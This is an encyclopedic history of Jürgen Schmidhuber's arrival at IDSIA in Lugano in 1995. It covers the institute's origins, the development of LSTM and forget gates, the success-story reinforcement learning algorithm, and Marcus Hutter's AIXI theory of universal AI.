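# Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA: his arrival in 1995 and the making of the Swiss AI Lab

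## The institute in Lugano and Schmidhuber's arrival in 1995

The Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale (IDSIA) is an artificial intelligence research institute in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino. Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian industrialist and philanthropist, founded it in the late 1980s. It now belongs jointly to the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) and SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber came to IDSIA from the Technical University of Munich in 1995 and became one of its directors. He is best known for his part in long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can retain information over long stretches of input. When he arrived, the institute was about seven years old, had no university backing and had recently almost closed.

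### The founding and the crisis of 1993

Dalle Molle, born in Venice in 1908, made his fortune from Cynar, an artichoke aperitif. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* (2018), he dreamed of a utopia built on the labour of intelligent machines. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle* describes his aims more soberly, saying he believed that technology should free people from tedious tasks and make communication and travel easier, and that science should be judged by the well-being of society. He set up his foundation "for Quality of Life" in Lugano in 1971, according to *Remembering Angelo Dalle Molle the visionary behind Cynar and tomorrow's technology*, from the Italian news agency 9colonne.

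The foundation created four institutes, all in Switzerland. One studied medicinal plants, and the other three dealt with language, artificial intelligence and machine perception. IDSIA was the second of those three to open. The Dalle Molle Foundation gives the year as 1987 in its account of the founder and as 1988 in *The Institutes*. The later date is safer, since IDSIA celebrated its 35th anniversary in September 2023.

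At that celebration, Carlo Lepori, a physicist who had worked with IDSIA from the beginning, recalled that Dalle Molle wanted machines to understand human beings and did not want people to have to communicate with computers in binary code (USI, 2023). Lugano already had some people interested in computing, including a group of professors at the local engineering school, and the institute's first home was in what is now the USI library. Dalle Molle gave millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. USI reports that IDSIA also received "significant public funding" in its early years in addition to the foundation's contribution, which left the institute exposed to the opinion of local politicians.

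By 1993 Ticino was planning a university of its own. Giuseppe Buffi, who ran the canton's education department, put an official named Mauro Martinoni in charge of the project and invited him to visit IDSIA. Martinoni recalled that the institute had a good reputation in the rest of Switzerland but a poor one in Ticino, and that "the idea was to close it down". A man in shorts and a T-shirt received him. He then met Lepori and Luca Maria Gambardella, an Italian computer scientist in his early thirties, and the meeting gave him hope for the institute's future.

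Martinoni told this story thirty years later at a party for the institute, an occasion that favored a happy ending. He named no sums, and he did not explain what people in Ticino held against IDSIA or who finally decided to keep it. Still, he had been on the canton's side and had no obvious reason to invent a plan for closure. Schmidhuber, who does not appear in the story, arrived two years later, when the institute had escaped closure for the time being but its future was not yet secure.

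### Schmidhuber before Lugano

Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, earned his diploma at TU Munich in 1987 and his doctorate in 1991, according to *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a profile by KAUST, the Saudi university where he now works. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Colorado, as TUM reported in its gazette in 2004, and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Munich in 1993. *Jurgen Schmidhuber*, a lecturer's biography on VideoLectures, places the American stay at the University of Colorado at Boulder. He spent the rest of his academic career before 1995 at TU Munich.

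He worked on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody writes the rules for turning an input into an output.

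A recurrent neural network also has feedback connections, so earlier inputs can affect what it does next. Schmidhuber likes to illustrate this with a puzzle: given a string of digits such as 01100, is the number of 1s odd or even? A recurrent network can process the digits one at a time, keeping the current answer in its feedback loop and flipping it at every 1, so it can handle a string of any length. In practice, early recurrent networks were poor at learning to use information from far back in the input. Schmidhuber and his students worked on this problem from the start of the 1990s.

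He also worked on reinforcement learning, in which the learner is never shown the correct answer. It acts, receives rewards or penalties, often long after the actions that led to them, and must learn which behaviour brings the most reward over time. On his homepage, Schmidhuber writes that most traditional work in this field dealt with reactive learners, whose next action depends only on what they sense at that moment. Such a learner fails in a building with two identical corridors, one of which leads to the exit, because the right turn depends on where it has been. His own methods, from 1989 on, were meant to learn to use memory as well, and so combined the two subjects.

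Much of the work he brought with him dates from 1990 and 1991. In an interview with 田 (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he described a 1990 system he called "artificial curiosity". One network produces outputs, and a second predicts how the environment will react to them. The second network adjusts itself to minimize its prediction error, while the first adjusts itself to maximize it, and so keeps producing outputs whose effects the second has not yet learned to predict.

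A technical report of 30 April 1991 dealt with long sequences. According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, Schmidhuber stacked recurrent networks. Each tried to predict its next input and passed upward only the inputs it had failed to predict, so the higher networks had a much shorter sequence to process. The report also described how to compress one network's knowledge into another without the second losing its old skills. That June, Sepp Hochreiter, a diploma student under Schmidhuber, submitted the thesis from which LSTM later grew. Another line of work, on "fast weights", used one slowly changing network to control the rapidly changing connections of another, which served as a short-term memory.

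Schmidhuber now presents these papers as the foundations of generative AI, but not everyone accepts that. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, told him at a conference in 2016 that he did not find the older work very similar to his own. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, which reports the exchange, neural networks looked unpromising to most computer scientists before the 2000s. When Schmidhuber moved to Lugano in 1995, he was in his early thirties, well qualified by German standards, and committed to an unfashionable line of research.

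### The move

TUM and KAUST both date Schmidhuber's arrival to 1995, as does the Swiss newspaper Le Temps in a timeline beside its 2020 portrait of him. Bloomberg Businessweek wrote in 2018 that he had spent 23 years in Lugano, which fits that date. None of them gives the month, says who recruited him or explains why he left Munich.

Bloomberg Businessweek calls Schmidhuber "an early hire", though he came seven years after the institute was founded. At the institute's anniversary in 2023, Gambardella said that it had always had the courage and humility to look for people smarter than its own leaders. He was speaking of recruitment in general, and USI's report does not connect the remark to 1995, though it is consistent with Gambardella having helped bring Schmidhuber to Lugano.

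Schmidhuber's motives are equally unclear. He told 田 that Switzerland is a great place for science, with more Nobel prizes, patents and citations per head than other countries, but he was explaining his later move from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. In the same interview he said that his best mentors had let him pursue his dreams without much interference. An institute outside the university system might well have appealed to him for that reason, but this is a guess, and he does not make the connection himself.

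The Technical University of Munich (TUM) appointed Schmidhuber to a professorship in cognitive robotics in 2004, while he was still a director at IDSIA. He held it until 2009.

### Who ran the institute

Sources differ on Schmidhuber's title in Lugano. TUM called him "Ko-Direktor" in 2004. American Scientist's *Jurgen Schmidhuber* calls him "codirector", and Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* still called him "Co-Director" in 2017. The VideoLectures biography lists him as "Director" since 1995. KAUST and Le Temps use "scientific director", also from 1995, but this looks like a later title applied retroactively. The Le Temps timeline places him at "Idsia USI-Supsi" in 1995, a name that doesn't fit that year because the institute had not yet joined those two institutions.

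USI (2021) reported that Gambardella had led the institute for 25 years when Andrea Rizzoli succeeded him in December 2020, which would mean he started at about the end of 1995. If the figure is exact, Gambardella took charge the same year Schmidhuber became a director, and the two events may have been parts of one reorganisation. Lepori was also a director. USI names all three men as former directors, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Carlo Lepori* describes him as co-director and as a professor of computer languages at SUPSI.

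The three most likely shared the title, while Gambardella ran the institute as a whole. Gambardella spoke for IDSIA about its funding, company projects and plans, for instance in an interview with Switzerland Global Enterprise, which promotes Swiss business abroad. Lepori had taught computer science at Lugano's engineering school, the forerunner of part of SUPSI, and was the natural link with teaching there. Schmidhuber led research on learning machines. However, nobody quoted here describes a formal division of duties in 1995, and the arrangement may well have changed over a quarter of a century. "Director of IDSIA since 1995" is a fair description of Schmidhuber as long as it isn't taken to mean that he was the only director or ran the whole institute.

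According to USI, Rizzoli headed the institute in 2023 with the support of three scientific directors: Schmidhuber, Marco Zaffalon and Cesare Alippi.

### The work he joined

IDSIA had begun with knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts about the world in a form that a program can reason with. According to the Dalle Molle Foundation, some of its researchers developed general methods and tools, and others worked on particular applications. This work was very different from research on neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no readable list of facts. Gambardella's research was closer to neural networks.

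His best-known subject was ant colony optimisation, a method for problems with far too many possible solutions to check one by one. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With only 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible trips. Real ants find short paths by leaving a scent, called pheromone, for other ants to follow, and the program imitates this. Each artificial ant builds a round trip one city at a time. From city i, it chooses the next city j with a probability proportional to τ × (1/d)^β, where τ is the amount of artificial pheromone on the road from i to j, d is the length of the road, and β sets how strongly the ants prefer short roads. If two roads have equal pheromone and β is 2, a city 10 kilometres away is four times as likely to be chosen as one 20 kilometres away. After each round,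 the program adds pheromone to the roads in the best trips and lets some evaporate from every road, so that good trips attract more ants in the next round and the traces of bad choices fade. IDSIA's versions also use local search, which makes small changes to a finished trip, such as exchanging two of its roads, and keeps those that shorten it.

Gambardella and Marco Dorigo, his main collaborator on the method, published two papers on ant colonies and the travelling salesman problem in 1997, so this research ran alongside Schmidhuber's during his first years in Lugano. It later led to a spin-off company, AntOptima. IDSIA reported, on the page now headed *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind*, that *The Economist* had covered the research's practical uses in an article mentioning Gambardella and his colleague Gianni Di Caro.

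Neither artificial ants nor reinforcement learners are given the right answer. Both improve only because good results make the choices behind them more likely. But Gambardella used his ants to search for good solutions to well-defined practical problems, such as routing, while Schmidhuber wanted machines that could learn almost anything, including how to learn.

### Joining the universities

Dalle Molle had wanted research free from what SUPSI calls the bureaucratic constraints typical of universities, but a dozen years after its founding his institute belonged to two of them, USI and SUPSI. Martinoni put the "final recognition" of IDSIA at ten years after the founding, which would mean about 1998, and linked it to the creation of the canton's university system. Gambardella gave 1999 as the date of the affiliation, and SUPSI gives 2000. USI writes that IDSIA has had the task of forming a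 "bridge" between the two institutions since they were created. The dates may refer to different steps, with the role agreed first and the legal tie following later, but none of these accounts gives the sequence.

USI leans towards basic research and SUPSI towards applications. IDSIA was meant to do both and to carry results between the two. Mauro Dell'Ambrogio, who held senior posts at both institutions, called IDSIA's double affiliation unique in Switzerland.

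It also changed where the money came from. Rizzoli said in 2021 that IDSIA no longer relied on the foundation's initial funding. By then the canton supported it through the two institutions, and the rest came from work with companies and from competitive grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the innovation agency Innosuisse and the European Commission. SUPSI names UBS, Novartis and Mastercard among the partners. Rizzoli added that the total was often small compared with what the institute's international competitors could spend. None of these accounts gives yearly figures, so it is hard to tell how quickly the foundation's share shrank or how much of it was left when Schmidhuber arrived. The canton's support gave regular funding to an institute it had considered closing in 1993.

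The VideoLectures biography dates Schmidhuber's SUPSI professorship to 2003 and his chair at USI to 2009. By these dates, he was a director of the institute for eight years before becoming a professor at either of the institutions it came to serve.

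## Neural networks and reinforcement learning after the move

Schmidhuber arrived in Lugano with unfinished work. The two lines that best show what he brought to IDSIA are LSTM, which made him famous, and the success-story algorithm, a much less widely known rule for reinforcement learning. Both started in a series of Munich technical reports and continued in publications with IDSIA's address.

### LSTM between Munich and Lugano

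LSTM got its name in a technical report, *Long Short-Term Memory*, by Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), which has a TU Munich report number, FKI-207-95. The version revised in December 1996 lists Hochreiter at TU Munich and Schmidhuber at IDSIA, Corso Elvezia 36, Lugano. They thank the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funder, for a grant.

The central insight predated the move. In his 1991 thesis, Hochreiter had worked out why recurrent networks fail on long sequences, and the two men review that analysis before they offer their remedy. They add that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994. Schmidhuber has never claimed this part for himself. In *Deep Learning* (2019), a retrospective he has revised several times, he calls the thesis one of the most important documents in the history of machine learning, and in a talk on Serious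 Science he said that it already contained the first idea of LSTM. He has often argued with other researchers over credit, which makes the credit he gives Hochreiter somewhat more convincing. Neither the retrospective nor the talk separates the two men's contributions to the 1995 design.

Hochreiter analysed a problem with the error signal, the gap between the actual and the desired output, which a training program passes backwards through the network. In a recurrent network the signal also travels back in time, one step for each item of input. At every step the program multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on the strength of the connection and on how steeply the unit responds to its input. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.0027% of the signal is left after 100 steps. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37%, and a factor of 1.0 leaves all of it. If the factor is above 1, the signal grows, almost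 14,000-fold at 1.1, and learning becomes unstable.

The units commonly used at the time had a logistic response curve, whose slope is at most 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 unless the connection is stronger than 4. Stronger connections don't solve the problem, because they push the unit onto the flat part of its curve, where the slope shrinks faster than the strength grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it magnifies recent and distant errors equally.

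### The memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave each LSTM memory cell a unit that feeds its own value back to itself at a fixed strength of 1.0, so the stored value and any error signal inside the cell stay the same from one step to the next.

On its own, such a unit works badly. The same incoming connection has to store an important input and then ignore everything that follows. The same outgoing connection has to deliver the stored value at the right moment and keep it from disturbing other units until then. LSTM therefore adds two gates, which are small units with an output between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The network learns when to open them. In simplified notation:

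s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

Here s is the value stored in the cell, g is the new input after scaling, i is the input gate and o is the output gate. The function h squeezes the stored value into the range from −1 to 1, and y is the output to the rest of the network. Suppose the cell is empty and its input gate is fully open when an important symbol arrives, giving g a value of 0.8. The stored value becomes 0.8. If the input gate then closes for 100 steps, the stored value stays at 0.8 whatever inputs arrive in the meantime, and the output gate can release it when it is needed.

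The training method also required little computation. It carries error signals back through time only inside the memory cells and cuts them off once they leave, so the computation per time step grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

### Experiments and lucky guesses

In one experiment in the revised report, the network received one of two sequences of 101 symbols. They were identical except that one began and ended with x and the other with y. To predict the last symbol, the network had to remember the first for 100 steps. The two standard training methods never succeeded, even after five million sequences. Schmidhuber's stack of networks from 1991 succeeded in a third of its trials, after 32,400 sequences on average. LSTM succeeded in every trial, after an average of 5,040.

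The authors then replaced the fixed symbols in the middle with random ones. Schmidhuber's 1991 stack, which relies on having predictable stretches to compress, failed. LSTM still succeeded every time and needed only slightly more training, 5,680 sequences.

*LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, a paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber for the 1996 NIPS conference, showed that some of the field's favourite tests were so easy that good results on them meant little. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set all of a network's connection strengths at random, checked whether it worked, and started again if it didn't. One benchmark asks a network to classify a long sequence by its first number, when all the others are noise. The best of six methods Bengio and colleagues had tested needed 6,400 sequences, and a later method from Bengio's group needed 2,900 trials. Random guessing took 718 attempts on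 average, on much longer sequences. With a network of only three adjustable strengths, it took 22.

These counts are not strictly comparable, because one guess may be tested on as many as 100 training sequences before it passes. The paper also includes an objection from Bengio that guessing might do worse with other kinds of noise or other ways of presenting the input. In a companion paper, *Bridging Long Time Lags by Weight Guessing and "Long Short Term Memory"*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explained that they did not recommend guessing, but that success on a benchmark which guessing can solve is no evidence for a sophisticated method. This applied to LSTM too, which needed more than 27,000 sequences on a 100-step version of the same task.

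For a harder test, they devised the "adding problem". The network reads a long list of random numbers between −1 and 1, two of which are marked, and then must report the sum of those two. If the marked numbers are 0.6 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4, which is rescaled to a target of 0.6. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.04 of the target. Guessing connection strengths at random fails here because very few settings are precise enough. With lists of at least 100 items, LSTM learned the task after an average of 74,000 training sequences. With lists of at least 1,000 items, it needed 853,000, and then got about one answer wrong in a test of 2,560.

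"Long Short-Term Memory" described limitations of LSTM, including its difficulty with Schmidhuber's odd-or-even puzzle. On sequences of 500 digits or more, random guessing found a solution in as few as 250 attempts, while LSTM with its usual training could not solve the task quickly. A network that tracks only some of the digits does no better than chance, so gradual training has no partial success to build on. All the experiments used artificial data, and work on speech, music and time series prediction was still planned.

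According to Schmidhuber, LSTM failed its first peer review in 1995. The main article, *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* with the same two addresses.

### The forget gate

The 1997 memory cell added each new input to its stored value and had no way to clear the old value. This did no harm in most early experiments, because the researchers reset the network to zero after every sequence. But real speech or sensor data may arrive as a continuous stream with no marked boundaries between sequences.

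If a cell takes in an average of 0.1 per step, for example, it holds 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000. The function h is almost flat at 10, with a slope below 0.0001, so the cell's output hardly changes with its contents and almost no error signal can get back in. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber already knew about this drift in 1996. Their remedy was to start training with the input gates nearly closed, which slows the drift at the beginning but doesn't empty a full cell.

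The lasting solution came from Lugano. Felix Gers, a doctoral student, worked on it with Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins, a cognitive scientist, and they issued it as an IDSIA technical report in 1999. The journal version, *Learning to Forget*, by Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), followed a year later. They added a third gate, f, which multiplies the old value before the cell adds anything new:

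s(t) = f(t) × s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

At f = 1 the cell behaves as before, and at f = 0 it discards its old value. In between, it forgets gradually, so that after ten steps at f = 0.9 about 35% of the old value is left. This brings back the shrinking factor that LSTM was meant to remove, but now the network learns when to apply it.

For their test, Gers and colleagues took benchmarks on which the original LSTM had outperformed other methods and turned them into continuous streams. One was the embedded Reber grammar, a set of rules for producing strings of letters. The network has to predict each next letter, and near the end of a string it needs to remember the second letter. In the new version, the strings followed one another without a break or a reset. Every earlier method failed, including the original LSTM, while LSTM with forget gates solved the tasks easily. It was a fair test of this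 weakness because the original LSTM had already mastered the separate strings, so the difficulty lay in the missing resets.

Gers completed a doctoral thesis on LSTM in 2001 at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002) added "peephole connections", which gave the gates direct access to the stored value. The network could then distinguish signals spaced 50 steps apart from signals spaced 49 steps apart. In 1996 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had thought that such fine distinctions would need a separate counting mechanism.

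### From benchmarks to contests

In 2004 the group first used LSTM successfully on speech, in a paper led by Alex Graves, another of Schmidhuber's students. Connectionist temporal classification, a training method from 2006, then let a network learn from a recording and its transcript without anyone marking which stretch of sound belonged to which letter. In 2009, LSTM trained this way won its first public competitions, three handwriting contests at the ICDAR conference, for French, Farsi and Arabic. Schmidhuber calls these the first international competitions won by a recurrent network. He credits Graves for the wins and says cheaper computing made them possible.

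The group's best-known contest wins of 2011 and 2012 came from its long-standing interest in deep networks but owed little to the memory cell. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA used graphics processors to train deep networks without feedback connections. They won a contest in recognising traffic signs in 2011, and in 2012 they won contests in tracing nerve cells in microscope images and in finding dividing cells in breast tissue.

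### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's other line of work dealt with learners that change their own behavior and must determine which changes were worth making. In a list of papers in his 2017 slides, *Jurgen Schmidhuber*, he traces this work to a 1994 Munich report. The fullest early account came from Lugano in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997). Marco Wiering, a Dutch reinforcement learning researcher, and Jieyu Zhao both listed IDSIA as their affiliation.

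The learner has a single lifetime, and its clock never resets. Before it changes its behaviour, it saves the old settings on a stack, along with the time and the total reward so far. Now and then it calculates the reward per step since the most recent change that still stands. If this is not higher than the reward per step since the change before it, the learner restores the old settings and repeats the check on the previous change. For the oldest change, the reward per step since then has to be higher than the average over the learner's whole lifetime.

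Suppose the total reward after 100 steps is 10, or 0.10 a step. The learner made one change at step 60, when the reward stood at 4, and has since earned 6 in 40 steps, or 0.15 a step. It made another at step 90, when the reward stood at 9, and has since earned 1 in 10 steps, or 0.10 a step. The learner undoes the later change because 0.10 is below 0.15, the rate since the earlier change. It keeps the earlier change because 0.15 is above the overall rate of 0.10.

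The earlier change stays only for now. If the next 50 steps bring no reward, the lifetime average drops to 10/150, or 0.067, and the average since step 60 drops to 6/90, also 0.067. The earlier change then no longer beats the lifetime average, so the next check removes it.

An early change gets credit for everything that follows, including later improvements that it made possible. Time spent learning also counts, so a slow method has to improve results enough to make up for the time it takes. The rule doesn't require the learner to see everything relevant at each moment.

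### The maze experiments

The rule doesn't generate changes itself, so the authors combined it with other methods, mainly Levin search, which Leonid Levin had proposed in 1973. Levin search tries small programs, giving each a share of running time in proportion to its probability, then doubles the total time and tries again. It therefore finds probable, fast programs first, and a program stuck in an endless loop can't stop the others from running.

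They first tested Levin search alone, in a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether there was an opening to its left or right, so many places looked the same. After about 97 million steps, the search found a short program that followed the shortest route, 127 steps long: walk to the fifth opening on the left, turn left, and do this six times. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to find the goal within a billion steps with limited information. A third version, which could tell all 952 squares apart, needed only about 695,000 steps. Levin search was therefore useful when the agent couldn't tell where it was and the maze had a simple solution.

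The second experiment added the success-story algorithm and used a smaller maze with seven goals of increasing difficulty. The agent practised on the first four goals, then on five, six and finally all seven. An "adaptive" version of Levin search raised the probability of instructions that had been part of successful programs. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, that each method needed the first time it faced each set of goals. The two adaptive methods carried what they had learned from one set of goals to the next.

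| Goals to find | Levin search | Adaptive search | Adaptive search with the success-story algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 1–5 | 1,024 | 487 | 345 |
| 1–6 | 10,530 | 192 | 85 |
| 1–7 | 27,820 | 289 | 230 |

Most of the gain came from learning from earlier successes. On the full set of goals, that alone made the search almost 100 times faster, and the success-story algorithm cut the search by another fifth. Its effect was largest when the sixth goal appeared. The agent had become too biased toward its solution for the fifth, and the algorithm undid some of the changes behind that bias when the rewards stopped. Over the whole experiment, the algorithm roughly halved the number of steps and kept only 63 changes, compared with 996 without it.

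The algorithm also made the method less sensitive to its settings. Without it, the adaptive search worked only if it changed its probabilities slowly, and the authors had to find a good speed by trial and error. With the algorithm, the search solved all the tasks in acceptable time at every speed they tried.

In other experiments, some of the learner's instructions altered its own probabilities, so it could also change how it changed itself. Two such agents shared a large area with obstacles. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the way to the goal. Over 130,000 trials, the average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60.

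The paper lists several limits. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour, and nobody can predict how fast a learner will improve. If rewards keep falling whatever the learner does, the algorithm ends up keeping no changes. For simple mazes in which the agent can see where it is, older methods were already efficient.

Another weakness is that the learner has a single life and sees each change play out only once, so a useless change followed by a lucky streak looks like a success until the luck runs out. Schmidhuber himself later criticized part of the 1997 work. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), he described earlier attempts to adapt Levin search from task to task as heuristic and prone to overfitting, meaning that they fit old tasks too closely to help with new ones. This criticism applies to the adaptive search but not to the rule for undoing changes.

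### How quickly the work grew

The LSTM papers of 1995 and 1996 acknowledge only the German grant. The success-story paper of 1997 has three authors, all at IDSIA, and acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation for "incremental self-improvement". The grant number ends in 95, which suggests that Schmidhuber applied for it in the year he arrived. Within about two years, then, he had Swiss funding and at least two colleagues working on reinforcement learning with him. The 1997 paper also thanks the ant colony researchers Gambardella and Dorigo for discussions.

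LSTM took longer to become a research topic in Lugano. Schmidhuber writes that Gers, Graves and others improved it with funding from his "Swiss LSTM grants", but the first clear sign of a team working on it at IDSIA is the 1999 report on forget gates, four years after the move.

Outsiders had also begun to notice the change. KFKI's *Neural network labs around the world*, an undated Hungarian web directory, lists IDSIA's research as neural networks, reinforcement learning and robotics. The directory probably dates from the 1990s, because it links to servers for Gopher, an early rival of the web. The entry omits ant colonies and knowledge representation, though there was little reason to include either in a directory of neural network labs.

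## Universal AI: the work of Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a German physicist and computer scientist, joined Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA. He brought a theory of an ideal agent, which he named AIXI, that would do well in any environment a computer could simulate. He called the wider subject universal AI. Hutter first asked what the best possible behaviour would be, and left aside the question of how to build such an agent.

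### From Munich to Lugano

Hutter came from industry. After a doctorate in particle physics, he worked full-time at BrainLAB, a medical software company, from 1996 to 2000, according to his *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*. Twenty years later, in *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he traced AIXI to a problem he had worked on at BrainLAB: image interpolation, in which a program fills in missing detail when it enlarges a picture. He had found a good method and wondered what the best one would be. His answer was to choose the simplest picture that turns back into the original when a program coarsens it. To define "simplest" precisely, he thought of measuring complexity by compression, and guessed correctly that someone had already had the idea. He then combined it with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

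Documents from the time fit this recollection. The first AIXI paper, Hutter's 62-page *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, dates from April 2000 and lists a private address in Munich, with no institution. Hutter's web page for the paper lists talks at IDSIA on 5 April 2000 and at TU Munich on 4 May. By 16 December he was giving IDSIA as his affiliation, on the technical report *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000). He gave the same affiliation in January 2003 on a longer survey, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he stayed at IDSIA for six years.

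Schmidhuber (2008), in *Jobs at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA*, called the institute "the origin of the first mathematical theory of optimal universal artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this is wrong. The April paper already defined the ideal agent, a computable version of it and a way of ranking agents by intelligence. Hutter and Schmidhuber may have been in touch before the talk at IDSIA, but 62 pages of mathematics take more than a few days to write, and Hutter did not yet use the institute's address.

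IDSIA has a much better case for the theory's development. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) linked AIXI to his Swiss National Science Foundation grant, number 61847. He also named a grant that supported Hutter's work on prediction, "Unification of Universal Induction and Sequential Decision Theory". That title nearly describes AIXI, so this is probably the same grant. In 2008 Schmidhuber also credited IDSIA with "self-referential universal problem solvers". The record supports him on this point, since he published his Gödel machine as an IDSIA report in 2003.

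### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Because the environment's workings are unknown, the agent treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about them. It keeps only the programs that, given its past actions, reproduce all the observations and rewards so far.

Many programs will pass this test. If the agent has seen a hundred 1s in a row, one program that fits prints 1 forever, and another prints a hundred 1s and then a hundred 0s. AIXI keeps both but gives the shorter one more weight. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is also the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit.

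The weighting comes from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who used it in the 1960s for a theory of prediction. Hutter added the choice of actions, using the standard method for planning in a known environment, which the mathematician Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s. The whole definition fits on one line:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

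Here k is the current cycle and m is the last one the agent plans for. The letters a, o and r stand for an action, an observation and a reward, with the cycle as a subscript. The braces show what each operation ranges over. Σ adds up all the cases, max takes the largest value, and arg max picks the action that gives it. U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is a simple abstract computer able to run any program. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, meaning that q, run on U with the agent's actions as input, outputs exactly that series of observations and rewards. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q).

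The formula is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI weighs each possible future by the programs that predict it, multiplies that weight by the total reward in that future, and works back to the present, assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and the agent has one move left. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the agent gives the first a probability of 8/9 and the second 1/9. The first program predicts a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left. The second predicts 0 for right and 5 for left. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9 for going right and 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 5 = 5/9 for going left, so the agent goes right. If the second program had predicted a reward of more than 8 for going left, the agent would have gone left, even though it gave that program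 a probability of only 1/9.

With more moves ahead, the same formula can lead AIXI to experiment, without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose both programs in the example now predict a reward of 1 for going right, while their predictions for going left stay the same. With one move remaining, going right is still better, because it earns 1 and going left earns an average of 5/9. With ten moves remaining, always going right earns 10. But if the agent tries left first, it finds out which program is correct. With probability 1/9 it earns 5 on all ten moves, and otherwise it earns nothing on the first move and 9 by going right on the rest. The average is 122/9, or about 13.6, so AIXI tries left.

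### What "optimal" means

For prediction alone, Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs is guaranteed to converge on the right probabilities if the data come from a source whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Schmidhuber's 2003 survey also reports a bound that Hutter proved on the extra loss from not knowing the source in advance. This extra loss is at most of the order of the square root of the loss that a predictor that knew the source would suffer. If the informed predictor's loss grows a hundredfold, the limit on the extra loss grows only about tenfold.

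Acting is harder than predicting because a bad action may do permanent damage. In his first paper, Hutter admitted that he had difficulty proving in what sense AIXI was optimal, and he had only a weak error bound for a very limited setting. He later showed that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in any class of environments where some agent can achieve this. No agent can do so in some classes. If the first move leads irreversibly to a good place or a bad one, and a learner can't tell beforehand which move leads where, it can't be sure of doing well.

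Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, shows how weak this guarantee is. Google's self-driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike proved that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI even from an agent that acts at random.

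### Why nobody can run AIXI

Calculating AIXI's weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the past data. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all programs that never finish. A computer could improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how accurate those estimates were. A 5-bit program that is still running might produce the right data tomorrow, and it would then have 32 times the weight of a 10-bit program that fits the data today.

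Hutter's first paper therefore included a time-bounded version, now called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. Because a program could be chosen just for overestimating its reward, AIXItl accepts only programs that it has proved never overestimate. It then follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits of time and length, when agents are compared by estimates that provably are not too high.

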